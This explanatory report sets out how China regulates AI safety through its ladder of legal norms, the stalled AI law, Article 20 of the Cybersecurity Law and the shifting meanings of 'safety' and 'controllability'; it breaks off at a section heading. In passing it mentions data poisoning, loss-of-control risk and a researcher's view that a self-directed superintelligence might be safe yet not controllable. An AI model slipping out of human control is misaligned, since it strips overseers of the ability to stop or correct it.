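# How China regulates AI safety by law, and what legal scholars make of it

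## Who makes law in China, and what kinds of rule are there?

China has no single, overarching law on artificial intelligence (AI). Communist Party leaders have promised AI that is "safe and controllable", and since 2022 state agencies have turned parts of that promise into binding rules, one technology at a time, starting with recommendation algorithms, then synthetic media, generative AI, labels on machine-made content and, in 2026, AI companions. These rules rest on older general statutes about cybersecurity, data and personal information, and technical standards provide the detail. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, an overview for practitioners, calls the method a "small-incision" approach.

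The documents differ a good deal in legal force, so how binding a promise of safe AI is depends on the kind of document that contains it. The legislature can impose some things by statute that a ministry cannot impose by its own order, and a technical committee can impose almost nothing by itself.

### The ladder of norms

The main source on lawmaking is the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), which sets out who may make each kind of rule, by what procedure, and which rule prevails in a conflict. The law dates from 2000 and took its present form in March 2023. The Constitution ranks highest, followed by statutes, administrative regulations, and then local regulations and ministerial rules.

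Party decisions are not part of that ranking, although they come first in practice. A Party decision is a policy document adopted by the Party's leading bodies. It binds the Party's members and organisations, and so in effect the people who run ministries and draft bills. It is not law, and no agency can fine a company merely for acting against it. It affects those outside the Party through the state, whose lawmaking is under Party leadership according to Article 3 of the Legislation Law. In the NPC Standing Committee's official explanation of the law's 2023 amendment, *关于《中华人民共和国立法法（修正草案）》的说明* (2023), Vice-Chairman Wang Chen described lawmaking as turning the Party's positions and the people's will into the will of the state by legal procedure.

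Statutes (*falü*) come from the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, which meets once a year, or from its Standing Committee, which passes most of them between the yearly sessions. They bind everyone, government included, and may not contravene the Constitution. Some matters the National People's Congress has reserved to statute alone. Article 11 lists them:

- state sovereignty, the powers of state organs, and regional and community self-government;
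- crimes and punishments, and any restriction of political rights or personal freedom;
- the basics of taxation, and the expropriation of non-state property;
- the basic civil, economic, fiscal, customs, financial and foreign-trade systems;
- litigation and the basics of arbitration.

A final item covers other matters that require a statute. The legislature may let the State Council make rules on some of the listed matters, normally for no more than five years, but never on criminal punishment, personal freedom or the judicial system. The list does not mention technology or product safety, so an agency can write rules on AI without waiting for an AI statute. A new crime of releasing an untested model would need a statute, however, and a change to the basic principles of civil liability probably would too.

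The State Council, China's cabinet, issues administrative regulations, which apply nationwide. They may implement a statute or cover matters within the State Council's own constitutional powers. Statutes override them, and the NPC Standing Committee can annul any that contravene a statute or the Constitution. A revised procedure for making them took effect on 1 July 2026 and includes a faster route for urgent regulations of limited scope, as Xinhua reported in *China modifies procedures for formulation of administrative regulations* (2026).

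Departmental rules rank one level lower and matter most for AI. The law firm Han Kun's newsletter, *汉坤专递* (2026), describes the AI regime as a series of departmental rules and normative documents beneath the general statutes. Ministries, the central bank, the audit office and other agencies with regulatory powers directly under the State Council may each issue such rules within their own field, and the rules bind the companies and people active in it. When a subject falls to several departments, they must either issue the rule jointly or ask the State Council for an administrative regulation, which helps explain why several departments tend to issue AI rules together.

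The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, is usually the lead signatory on AI rules. It is both a Party and a state body. According to Legal 500, it led the work on most of the AI rules, and it also runs algorithm filing and security assessments. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and contributes to standards and ethics rules. The Ministry of Public Security, which directs the police, deals with AI-enabled fraud and deepfake offences. The State Administration for Market Regulation handles competition and consumer protection.

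Since 2023 the Legislation Law has also allowed "bodies prescribed by law" to issue departmental rules. *NPC 2023* (2023), an analysis on NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, gives the example of the State Cryptography Administration, a Party entity with only a nominal state identity that gained its rule-making power from a statute on cryptography. NPC Observer reads the change as allowing the Standing Committee to create more rule-makers, while holding them to the same limits as a ministry.

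Provincial and city people's congresses, or their standing committees, can also pass local regulations, which bind within their territory. Ordinary cities may do so only on a few subjects, such as urban development and environmental protection. Outside the reserved matters, a province may legislate where there is no national law yet, but its provisions become void if they conflict with a later statute or administrative regulation. Neither a local regulation nor a departmental rule automatically prevails over the other. If they conflict and it is unclear which applies, the State Council may decide in favor of the local regulation. If it favors the departmental rule, it must refer the question to the NPC Standing Committee.

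Normative documents rank below all of these. They are the many notices, opinions and guidelines that government offices issue to direct the officials under them. A company can learn a lot from them about how an agency will behave, but an agency may not use one to create a punishment.

The Standardisation Administration of China issues national standards, which are technical texts. Standards marked GB are mandatory, while those marked GB/T are recommended and formally voluntary. Legal 500 notes that regulators and industry still widely use GB/T standards to judge whether a company complies with the law. The administration issued 27 AI-related standards in 2025. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, is the important drafting body for AI safety. It also published the AI Safety Governance Framework (2024, revised in September 2025), which is not binding but has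 influenced later rules and standards.

### What a ministry may do by its own rule

A departmental rule must implement a statute or a regulation, decision or order of the State Council. Under Article 91 of the National People's Congress' Legislation Law, a ministry without such a basis may not reduce the rights of citizens or companies, add to their duties, expand its own powers or reduce its own statutory duties. The article does not specify how precise the basis must be, so it is unclear whether a clause directing the state to strengthen its oversight of a technology can support a detailed duty to test products. Whether the AI rules comply with Article 91 depends largely on how broadly one reads such clauses.

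The limits on punishing and licensing are sharper and come from the NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) and *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Licensing* (2019).

| Kind of rule | Penalties it may create | Licences it may create |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | All kinds | Yes |
| Administrative regulation | All except loss of personal freedom | Yes, where no statute covers the matter |
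| Local regulation | All except loss of personal freedom and of a business licence | Yes, where no statute or administrative regulation covers the matter |
| Departmental rule | A warning, a notice of criticism or a limited fine, where no statute or administrative regulation covers the violation | None |
| Normative document | None | None, apart from a published State Council decision |

Where a higher norm already punishes the conduct, the lower one may only add detail within the range of penalties already set.

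The penalty law leaves the ceiling on the "limited fine" to the State Council, which set it in November 2021 in its *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice on applying that law. Without the State Council's approval, a ministry may set a fine of at most 100,000 yuan (around 14,000 US dollars), or 200,000 yuan where the violation concerns life and health or financial safety and has done harm. Even below the ceiling, the fine may not exceed what a statute or administrative regulation sets for a similar violation. The State Council's *国务院关于进一步规范和监督罚款设定与实施的指导意见* (2024), a set of guidelines on fines, also bars a ministry from adding a fine where a statute or regulation punishes the conduct but not with a fine.

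A fine of 100,000 yuan is negligible for a large technology company. A ministry also cannot order a business to close or confiscate its gains on its own authority. To impose penalties that severe, it has to tie its rule to a statute or an administrative regulation that provides for them.

A ministry may not create a new licence, which the NPC Standing Committee defines as permission to carry on a specific activity, granted by an agency on application and after examination. A ministry may spell out how an existing licence works, but it may not attach conditions that conflict with a higher-ranking rule. A provincial government, by contrast, may create a temporary licence for a year in urgent cases. This limit on ministries matters for AI because several rules oblige companies to file an algorithm or model with the regulator, a step known as *bei'an*, and lawyers disagree on whether filing only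 notifies the regulator or is in effect a licence.

Supervision of departmental rules falls mainly to the State Council. Ministries must send it each new rule within 30 days, and it may change or annul the rule. The NPC Standing Committee runs a better-known system, "recording and review", in which any citizen or company may recommend that its staff examine a text. But Article 110 of the Legislation Law allows such recommendations for administrative and local regulations, not for departmental rules. Of the 2,309 documents that reached the Standing Committee in 2025, 50 were administrative regulations, nearly 2,000 were provincial and city regulations, and none were departmental rules, according to the NPCSC Legislative Affairs Commission's yearly report on the system, *关于2025年备案审查工作情况的报告* (2025). However, the commission reported that it was pressing for all administrative normative documents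 to come within the scope of review.

### How a bill becomes a statute

A ministry's leadership adopts a rule at a meeting, and the head of the ministry signs it. A statute takes much longer, and the process begins inside the Party. The Party centre approves the NPC Standing Committee's five-year legislative plan, and the annual plans follow from it. The centre stays involved after that approval. The Standing Committee's work plan for 2026, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), commits it to reporting to the Party centre both on major legislative matters the centre has decided and on major problems that arise along the way.

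The Council of Chairpersons, the Standing Committee's steering group, adopts and publishes the legislative plans. Since 2023 the plans have had to reflect the need for legislation in "key, emerging, and foreign-related fields", and NPC Observer counts AI among the emerging fields. The 2026 plan groups projects by how close they are to a vote. It scheduled fifteen bills for further readings and nineteen for a first reading. AI appears only on a further list of preparatory projects, which have no fixed date. The bodies concerned study and draft these projects, and the Standing Committee takes up a bill when circumstances allow.

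Ministries do much of the drafting. For a comprehensive law, a special committee of the NPC or the Standing Committee's staff may organise the drafting instead, and either may bring in outside experts or ask them to write a draft. The State Council, the supreme court, a special committee, certain other bodies, or ten members of the Standing Committee acting together can then submit the bill.

A bill usually goes through three readings in the Standing Committee. The sponsor explains the bill at the first, and the Constitution and Law Committee reports on its revisions at the second and third. After a reading, the Standing Committee publishes the draft for at least 30 days of public comment, unless the Council of Chairpersons decides otherwise. A majority of all Standing Committee members must approve the bill, and the president then signs it into law. If there is broad agreement, two readings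 are enough, or one for a narrow bill or an amendment. The 2023 amendment also allowed a single reading in an emergency. NPC Observer worried that this could let an entirely new statute pass without any public participation.

The readings can affect whether a bill becomes law. In April 2015 the State Council proposed to abolish the licence for inspecting and testing "special equipment" such as boilers and lifts. NPC Observer recounts that many lawmakers worried about safety, and that the bill never came to a vote and lapsed two years later. Under the present rules, the Council of Chairpersons could have stopped it from lapsing.

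### One duty on three rungs

Suppose that officials want every developer to test an AI model for dangerous behaviour before releasing it.

They could first put the test into a recommended national standard. The standard would probably be very concrete, with question sets, sample sizes and pass marks. A developer would not break the law just by ignoring it. It would still matter if regulators used it to decide whether the developer had met a separate, binding duty, but any penalty would then be for breaching that duty.

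A ministry can use a departmental rule to make the test compulsory for everyone within the rule's scope, provided that it can point to a basis in a statute or a State Council act. Generative AI is now regulated in roughly this way. Han Kun Law Offices explain that services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and complete a filing. If no statute or administrative regulation covered the violation, the ministry could set as penalties a warning, a notice of criticism or a fine within the State Council's ceiling. It could not lawfully require developers to get its approval of the test results before releasing a model, because that would be a new licensing requirement.

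By statute, the legislature could require approval before release, set fines in the millions, allow the regulator to shut down a service, and make it a crime to conceal a failed test. It could also bind the regulator, for instance by setting a deadline for decisions. No ministry could relax the statute's requirements by its own order.

The legislature can also pass a law that sets only general goals. The Standing Committee's 2025 amendment of the Cybersecurity Law added Article 20, which calls on the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and safety supervision. As Legal 500 observes, the article contains no detailed duties for companies, though it gives later AI rules a statutory basis. A ministry that wanted to require a safety test could cite Article 20, even though a developer who skipped the test would not violate the article itself.

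## How far has the Party's commitment on AI safety moved into statute?

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law is the closest China has come to a statute on AI safety. The commitment behind it dates from 2017, and the Party leadership has restated it several times since 2024. The wording changes slightly each time, and Chinese lawyers study the changes for signs of what the legislature will do next.

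### From the 2017 plan to the Politburo meeting of July 2026

The government, rather than the Party, set the first deadline. The State Council's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan aimed for a preliminary framework of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025, along with the ability to assess and control AI's safety risks. The Party's Plan for Building the Rule of Law in China (2020–2025) then called for timely research on the legal systems AI would need. Zhang Linghan, a professor of AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, cites both documents in a 2025 commentary, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025). The 2017 target was loose enough that China met it by the end of 2025 with a preliminary framework made up almost entirely of departmental rules.

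The commitment became more specific in July 2024, when the Third Plenum, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, adopted a long decision on reform. Its two items on AI were to improve the mechanisms for developing and governing generative AI and to establish "a regulatory system for AI safety", in Geopolitechs's translation. The Chinese word for "system", *zhidu*, can mean a statute, a body of ministerial rules or a settled administrative practice. So the Party committed the state to supervising AI safety but did not specify which of these it would use.

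Xi Jinping returned to the subject in April 2025, at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen or so leaders. He told officials to "improve systems and mechanisms for AI regulation" and to keep the initiative in both developing and governing the technology, as translated in David Cowhig's *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). He also called for faster work on laws, policies, rules of use and ethical codes, and for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

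Much of that list reappeared in October 2025, when the Fourth Plenum adopted the Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030). Under the recommendations, China should strengthen its governance of AI and "refine relevant laws, regulations, policies, systems, application standards, and ethical codes", according to Xinhua (2025). Laws come first in that sequence, but refining them does not require a new statute. The NPC Standing Committee refined the law on AI by amending an existing statute on 28 October, the day the Party published the recommendations.

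The recommendations were the Party's brief for the five-year plan. NPC committees examined the draft plan before the annual session in March 2026, as the Standing Committee's chairman, Zhao Leji, told deputies in his *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026). The same session considered a bill on national development planning. Zhao said the bill was meant to write into law the proven ways of making and carrying out such plans under the Party's leadership. The bill passed, but China still has no statute on AI.

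The security ministry reads the five-year plan as treating AI partly as a matter of national security. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) summarises an article in which the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, links better AI governance to the plan's reforms of the national security system.

The Politburo's most recent statements on AI governance are very short. In April 2026 it called for China to "improve AI governance", and on 30 July to "improve the AI governance system". National Business Daily's report on the July meeting (2026) has both versions, with the earlier one in a list of related headlines. The added word, *tixi* ("system"), suggests a more coordinated approach than a series of separate measures, but one word is weak evidence. Neither phrase mentions safety or law. In both texts, governance comes after "AI Plus", the State Council's campaign to spread AI through industry,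 public services and daily life, and after the growth of an "intelligent economy".

### From a named bill to "comprehensive legislation"

The yearly legislative plans are a better guide than the speeches to how close a bill is. The NPC Standing Committee has one, and the State Council has another for the bills and regulations it will prepare. The State Council's entry on AI has changed twice in four years.

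| State Council plan | What it contains on AI | Is there a named bill? |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A draft AI law, on the list of bills in preparation for the NPC Standing Committee | Yes |
| 2024 | The same entry | Yes |
| 2025 | "Advance legislation for the sound development of AI" | No |
| 2026 | Speed up "comprehensive legislation" for AI's healthy development, and improve legislation on its common elements and main uses | No |

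The 2023 plan committed the State Council to preparing a named draft AI law, but entries on the preparatory list carried no date, so the plan set no deadline for passing the law within the year. The entry appeared again in 2024, which meant that the draft had still not reached the legislature.

The 2025 plan no longer named an AI law. The NPC Standing Committee's plan, released the same day, had matching language, calling for the bodies concerned to research and draft "legislative items" on the sound development of AI, with deliberation to follow as appropriate. Zhang denied that this was a retreat. Geopolitechs sets out at length her view that the broader wording makes room for a top-level AI law together with laws on particular elements, such as data and algorithms, and on particular sectors. She also pointed out that bills regularly drop in and out of these plans. The Stamp Tax Law was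 not on every yearly plan before it passed, and the legislature adopted the Noise Pollution Prevention and Control Law under a different title from the one originally listed.

Those precedents show that a missing bill can still become law, but not that this one will. The change also made delay harder to detect. Anyone can see when a named bill is late, but "legislation for sound development" does not refer to a single law, and the state can advance it by amending an existing statute. The newsletter's author agreed with Zhang that China was not giving up on regulation, but would be "genuinely surprised" by a comprehensive framework like the European Union's AI Act.

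At the March 2025 NPC session, several deputies, including Quan Heng, Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, proposed a national AI law. They argued that the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law each deal mainly with a single element of AI, and that local regulations such as Shanghai's rank too low to govern a technology that people use across provincial borders.

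The 2026 plan is more ambitious, at least in its preface. The State Council released the plan on 11 May, and China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translates it in full. The preface adds the words "comprehensive" and "accelerated" and lists the common elements on which the State Council wants better legislation: data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, network security and supply-chain security. This is close to the layered arrangement Zhang described a year earlier, with one general law, or something like it, above narrower laws.

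The numbered lists that follow the preface contain no AI bill. They name fourteen bills for submission to the NPC Standing Committee, each with the ministry or agency that drafts it, and another 28 in preparation, including a cybercrime law and an amendment of the Product Quality Law. None of the 24 administrative regulations due for drafting or revision is about AI either, although the CAC and two ministries are to revise the Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services, a general regulation on online services. So in 2026 the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation on AI without publicly telling any ministry to write it. An AI bill could still be added, because the plan's last category covers any other project that the Party centre or the State Council may assign.

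The NPC Standing Committee's own plan for 2026 lists fifteen bills for further readings and nineteen for a first reading, but leaves AI in the preparatory group. In that group, the Committee names 22 statutes to make or amend, from a telecommunications law to the Blood Donation Law. It then adds four fields in which it wants legislation but names no statute: public finance and taxation, support for agriculture, online abuse and, last, "the healthy development of AI".

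The accompanying instruction on research, drafting and deliberation is almost word for word the same as in 2025. The State Council's language on AI therefore grew stronger between 2025 and 2026, while the legislature's barely changed. The Council of Chairpersons revised the legislature's plan on 20 April 2026 but left AI in the preparatory group. The plan has its own exception to the list. If the Party centre's decisions on matters such as new productive forces or national security require a law, the Standing Committee can take up a bill when the time is right, so an AI bill could be introduced without ever having been scheduled.

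Other official statements from the first half of 2026 fit the slower reading. In March the justice minister, He Rong, whose ministry coordinates the government's legislative work, promised faster *research* on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). She was more definite about airspace management, promising regulations within the year. Xinhua's English summary of the two plans, *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), covers road traffic, teachers, childcare and cross-border corruption but leaves out AI.

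Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the law institute of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is not worried about the pace. In Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), he describes the national route as sectoral rules first and a unified AI law later, once conditions are ripe. Scholars disagree about whether they are ripe now, but his account accurately describes what the plans contain.

### Article 20, clause by clause

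While the AI law was pending, the legislature added one article on AI to the 2016 Cybersecurity Law, which it was already revising. The amendment had its first reading in September 2025 and drew 162 public comments. Xinhua's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) reports that the version that went to a second reading on 24 October contained the AI provision. The Standing Committee passed the amendment on 28 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Wang Xiang, spokesperson for the Standing Committee's legislative staff, presented the provision as a response to growing demand for both AI governance and AI development. Xinhua also reported that Hao Ping, a member of the Standing Committee, wanted a framework that would make AI comply with safety standards, with advance assessments and continuous monitoring, but the article that passed is much less substantial.

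Its first paragraph is a single sentence with one subject, "the state", and five verbs. In the text that the NPC Standing Committee adopted, the state is to:

- support research on the basic theory of AI and the development of key technologies such as algorithms;
- advance the building of infrastructure such as training data and computing power;
- improve ethical norms for AI;
- strengthen risk monitoring and assessment, and safety supervision;
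- promote the application and healthy development of AI.

The clauses on research, infrastructure and application are industrial policy. They give officials a statutory reason to spend money on AI, but they set no amount and impose no obligations on the companies that benefit.

The ethics clause does not specify who will write the norms or whether anyone must follow them. Agencies already issue ethical guidance without a statute, so the clause mainly adds the legislature's approval, which could help a ministry that later wanted to make ethics review compulsory.

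The safety clause is the only one that writes the Party's commitment into law, and it leaves part of that commitment out. The Third Plenum had called on the state to *establish* a regulatory system for AI safety. The legislature kept the term for safety supervision, *anquan jianguan*, but told the state to *strengthen* it and omitted the word for "system". Strengthening implies that supervision already existed, and in October 2025 it consisted of the CAC's own apparatus of filings and security assessments under departmental rules. The clause thus endorses that apparatus without describing it. The legislature did not define the risks that the state should monitor, single out any class of model for closer attention, or require an assessment before release.

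A second paragraph encourages the use of AI and other new technologies to improve network security itself. It imposes no duty on developers either.

Article 20 therefore places obligations only on the state, and even those are vague. The article names no responsible agency and sets no deadline. A regulator that did nothing for three years would arguably have failed to "strengthen" supervision, but nobody outside government could easily make it act.

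Article 20 adds no duty to which a fine could attach, though it can seem to carry penalties because the same amendment steeply raised the law's fines. Zou Xuegeng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, discusses the fines immediately after Article 20 in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law in Cybersecurity* (2026) and treats the two together as proof that the law gives development and security equal weight. The top fine is now 10 million yuan (around 1.4 million US dollars) for a network operator and 1 million yuan for the individuals directly responsible. It applies when an operator neglects its statutory duties to protect network security and the consequences are especially serious. An AI company runs a network, so it can incur that fine like any other operator, for instance by leaving its systems open to attack.

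That fine is a hundred times the 100,000 yuan that a ministry can normally set by its own rule. But the Standing Committee wrote no safety duty for AI developers that would carry fines on the new scale. If it had written even one, the CAC would have had a penalty that a large company would notice.

Zou claims more broadly that the amendment fixed in statute the experience that regulators had gathered in scattered departmental rules, such as those on synthetic content and generative AI. That is true of the rules' principle that development and security should go together, but not of their contents. Zhi calls Article 20 a solid legal basis for trustworthy, reliable and controllable AI, but in the same Legal Daily interview he recommends that the state raise algorithm filing, transparency requirements and security assessments from departmental rules to a higher legal rank at a suitable time.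 His recommendation implies that Article 20 has not already done this.

In his March 2026 report, Zhao said the Cybersecurity Law revision strengthened legal accountability and the protection of data and personal information. He did not mention AI in that connection or present the article as a landmark.

### The push of autumn 2026

Two parts of the government with rather different interests pressed for more. Chen Yixin runs the Ministry of State Security, which is responsible for intelligence and the secret police. In September 2026 he published an article in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), with a title calling for a strong security barrier around AI.

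He listed six risks. The first was to political security, because hostile forces could use generative AI to produce rumours and harmful information cheaply and in bulk. The second was cyberattacks. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in capability, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (China Daily, 2026) summarises the other four as espionage and data leaks, foreign restrictions on technology, the failure of laws and ethical standards to keep up, and the changing nature of warfare. The list has no separate entry for accidents or loss of control.

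Chen wanted closer coordination among departments, stronger security reviews, and a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. He also called for faster progress on specific laws and regulations covering AI research, development, application and oversight. These would cover more than Article 20 does, and more than the current departmental rules, which mostly concern services offered to the public. But he asked for "laws and regulations" in the plural, so a set of separate measures would satisfy him as well as a single AI law would.

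Chen's article described innovation as the primary driving force and security as the baseline, and called for self-reliance in chips and software, so it was not a plea for caution about AI as such. The headline of Rao (2026), *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reflects both parts of this message. The article matters mostly because Chen heads the security ministry. If the ministry has a strong influence on the drafting of an AI law, the law is likely to prioritize the same threats he does.

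The National Development and Reform Commission, the State Council's economic planning agency, approached AI legislation from the perspective of industry, and its officials raised it at least three times in the second half of 2026. On 7 July Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, listed faster AI legislation under the heading "ensure safety and controllability". He was concerned about misuse of data, deepfakes and privacy leaks, and wanted AI that people use and people control, according to National Business Daily's *国家发展改革委披露人工智能产业"十五五"五大工作思路* (2026). Of the official statements from 2026, this one ties the Party's slogan most directly to lawmaking.

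On 31 July, the day after the Politburo meeting, the commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised to speed up the legislative process for an "AI law" (*rengong zhineng fa*), as Securities Times' *将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reported. The State Council had dropped that name from its plan in 2025. Jiang also repeated Xi's April 2025 formula about technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, according to IT Home's *将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). His wording suggests that officials still had a single law in mind, though it cannot put a bill back on the legislative plan.

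Wang gave the fullest statement on 3 November. He said the state would sum up its experience of governing AI and speed up "basic, comprehensive legislation" to supply the legal system for AI with its "four beams and eight pillars", a stock phrase for the main frame of a building. It would also speed up legislation on key uses and on shared elements such as data, computing power and algorithms, and set safety standards and ethical codes for the whole life cycle of AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) treated this as a new development.

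Much of it was in the State Council's plan in May. The new elements were the word "basic" (*jichuxing*), which points to a law that other AI rules would build on, and the commitment to life-cycle standards. A life cycle runs from design and training to use and retirement, so such standards could apply to a developer long before it opens a service to the public. However, Wang used the word "safety" for the standards and not for the comprehensive law, and he did not specify whether the standards would be mandatory or only recommended. The occasion may also be a clue to priorities, since Wang was speaking at a press conference on new sources of growth and spent part of it on plans to use AI in mining, high-altitude jobs and disaster relief, as Yicai's *健全"人工智能+"政策体系* (2026) reported.

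As of early December 2026, China has published no official draft of an AI law, and neither the State Council nor the legislature has announced a date for one. Scholars wrote the drafts in circulation. The next firm evidence should come from the NPC Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2027. The committee's chairpersons adopted the 2026 plan in principle on 24 December 2025 but published it only in May, so the public may not learn until well into 2027 whether AI has moved up to the bills due for a first reading.

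## What do "safety" and "controllability" mean in these texts?

In Article 20, the legislature told the state to strengthen *anquan* supervision of AI but did not define *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security". English translations vary even for documents from the same standards committee, TC260. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) translate *anquan* as "safety" in the title of the AI Safety Governance Framework and as "security" in the title of an emergency guide to generative AI.

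An official who promises *anquan* ("safety") may mean that chatbots will not embarrass the Party, that hackers will not get into AI systems, that users will not be harmed, or that people will still be able to switch the systems off. A ministry could cite Article 20 to support a rule on any of these. *Kekong* ("controllable") can be read about as broadly.

### Four meanings of *anquan*

The sense of "safety" most familiar to chatbot companies is political and content security. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, a departmental rule that the CAC and six other agencies issued in 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites subversion or damages the national image. Chen Yixin, the security minister, was referring to the same kind of security when he called AI-written political rumours "a direct threat to China's political,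 institutional and ideological security", in China Daily's translation. Because this kind of security protects the state and the Party, an answer can be unsafe even if it is true and useful to the person who asked.

Cybersecurity and data security protect networks and the information on them. The Cybersecurity Law defines cybersecurity partly as the "integrity, confidentiality and availability" of network data. AI can be the target of an attack or the means of one. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported on fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two of them high risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, one of the academy's concerns was how often an amateur could get complete attack code from a model. Chen also worried that some users in China carelessly send sensitive material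 abroad by processing it with foreign AI products.

A third meaning is protection of the people who use AI or are affected by it. The Interim Measures forbid providers to endanger others' "physical and mental health" and impose duties on discrimination, privacy and personal information. Some of these harms build up slowly. In *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对*, a Fudan University report on ethics and superintelligence, Yang Qingfeng and colleagues (2026) discuss an American man who killed himself after becoming emotionally attached to Google's Gemini, and whose father then sued the company. They argue that such a risk arises from the relationship rather than from a single fault, so the usual routine of identifying, measuring and then managing risks doesn't work. That probably goes too far, since testers can simulate long conversations, but it is a fair objection to tests made up of isolated questions.

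Finally, *anquan* can refer to dangers from the AI system itself, when nobody has attacked or misused it. These range from ordinary defects to the loss of human control. TC260's 2025 text includes the instruction to "prevent loss of control". Xinhua's July 2026 review of AI governance classes hallucinations and the "black box" problem (nobody can see how a model reaches its answers) as risks that arise within the technology, in contrast to derived risks such as manipulation and outdated law.

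Officials seldom distinguish these meanings. At a forum in November 2026, Liu Taizong of the Supreme People's Procuratorate, the national prosecution office, listed the algorithm black box, data poisoning and AI hallucinations together as new systemic security threats, according to China Daily's *Legal system must keep pace with AI growth* (2026). Data poisoning, the corruption of a model's training data, is usually an attack. The remedy is to keep attackers out, which does not stop a model from hallucinating.

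Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told People's Daily (2026) that privacy leaks and false information are short-term problems that developers can handle by repeatedly attacking, defending and re-evaluating their models. He saw aligning a superintelligent system with what humans want as the long-term problem, and doubted that present training methods would achieve it.

The ambiguity also affects what one can infer from official documents. In February 2025, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI, meaning loss of life or property on the scale of a major natural disaster. They may be right, but the list also includes data security,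 and since the plan uses only the word *anquan*, its drafters could have had a huge leak or a wave of fabricated news in mind.

### Three meanings of *kekong*

In its plainest sense, "controllable" means that people can direct a system and stop it. In September 2021 an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, which pair "controllable" with "trustworthy" in one of six basic requirements. Under that requirement, people may decline an AI service, and may stop interacting with it or halt the system at any time.

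A second meaning is that someone can be held responsible for an outcome afterwards. The 2021 norms make humans ultimately responsible, and the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China put to other governments in October 2023, calls for AI technologies that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced". Yang and colleagues explain that responsibility is hard to assign because the data supplier, developer, platform, deploying organisation and user all contribute to an outcome, and each can blame the others. They propose mostly administrative remedies: a defined chain of responsibility, logs, audits, and a rule that a human is ultimately answerable in high-risk settings.

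The third meaning concerns foreign suppliers. The phrase *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable", refers to China's control over its own supply of technology. Xi Jinping used *kekong* in both senses at the Politburo study session of April 2025, calling for an "independent and controllable" base of AI hardware and software and for AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable. When the word appears alone in a later slogan, readers cannot tell which sense the speaker means, and it may well be both.

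Each meaning suggests a different test. For human direction, the test is whether the system stops when someone presses the stop button. For responsibility, it is whether an accident can be traced through the records to a person. For independence, it is whether the system would keep running if a foreign company refused to sell any more chips or updates.

A system that a human can stop may still be hard to control in practice. The driver of a partly self-driving car must be ready to take over at any moment, but Yang and colleagues point out that a very reliable system dulls the driver's attention and emergency skills. The car can then be formally controllable even though the driver has stopped watching.

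Zeng told People's Daily that a superintelligence that developed its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism would be safer than one that merely had rules put into it from outside. Such a system would be safe because it was good, but it might not be controllable. The official slogans always pair safety with controllability, and so overlook the possibility that a system could have one without the other.

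### From the ethics norms to the slogan

The official wording has become shorter over the years, and it has lost some content on the way.

| Text | Wording | Who is to act |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical Norms, 2021 | "Controllable and trustworthy"; people may halt a system at any time | Anyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | AI always under human control; technologies that people can review, monitor and trace | Research and development bodies |
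| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | "Safety, reliability and controllability" | Party and state officials |
| Xi at the World AI Conference, July 2026 | "Ensure safety and controllability" | All countries |
| Liu Taizong, November 2026 | "Trustworthy, reliable and controllable" | Nobody in particular |

The 2021 norms give the user of an AI system something like a right. By 2023 the texts no longer mention the user, and instead give developers a duty to keep AI under human control and make it traceable. The later formulas list "controllable" as a quality AI ought to have, without specifying who should be able to control it or how. They also add "reliable", but this is mainly about performance, and a system can reliably do something nobody wants it to do.

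The small differences between the recent versions are probably not significant. Liu's formula leaves out *anquan*, but the rest of his speech was about security threats, so the omission was almost certainly not deliberate. None of the five binds companies, because the expert committee had no power to make rules, the Initiative is a diplomatic proposal, and the others are speeches.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

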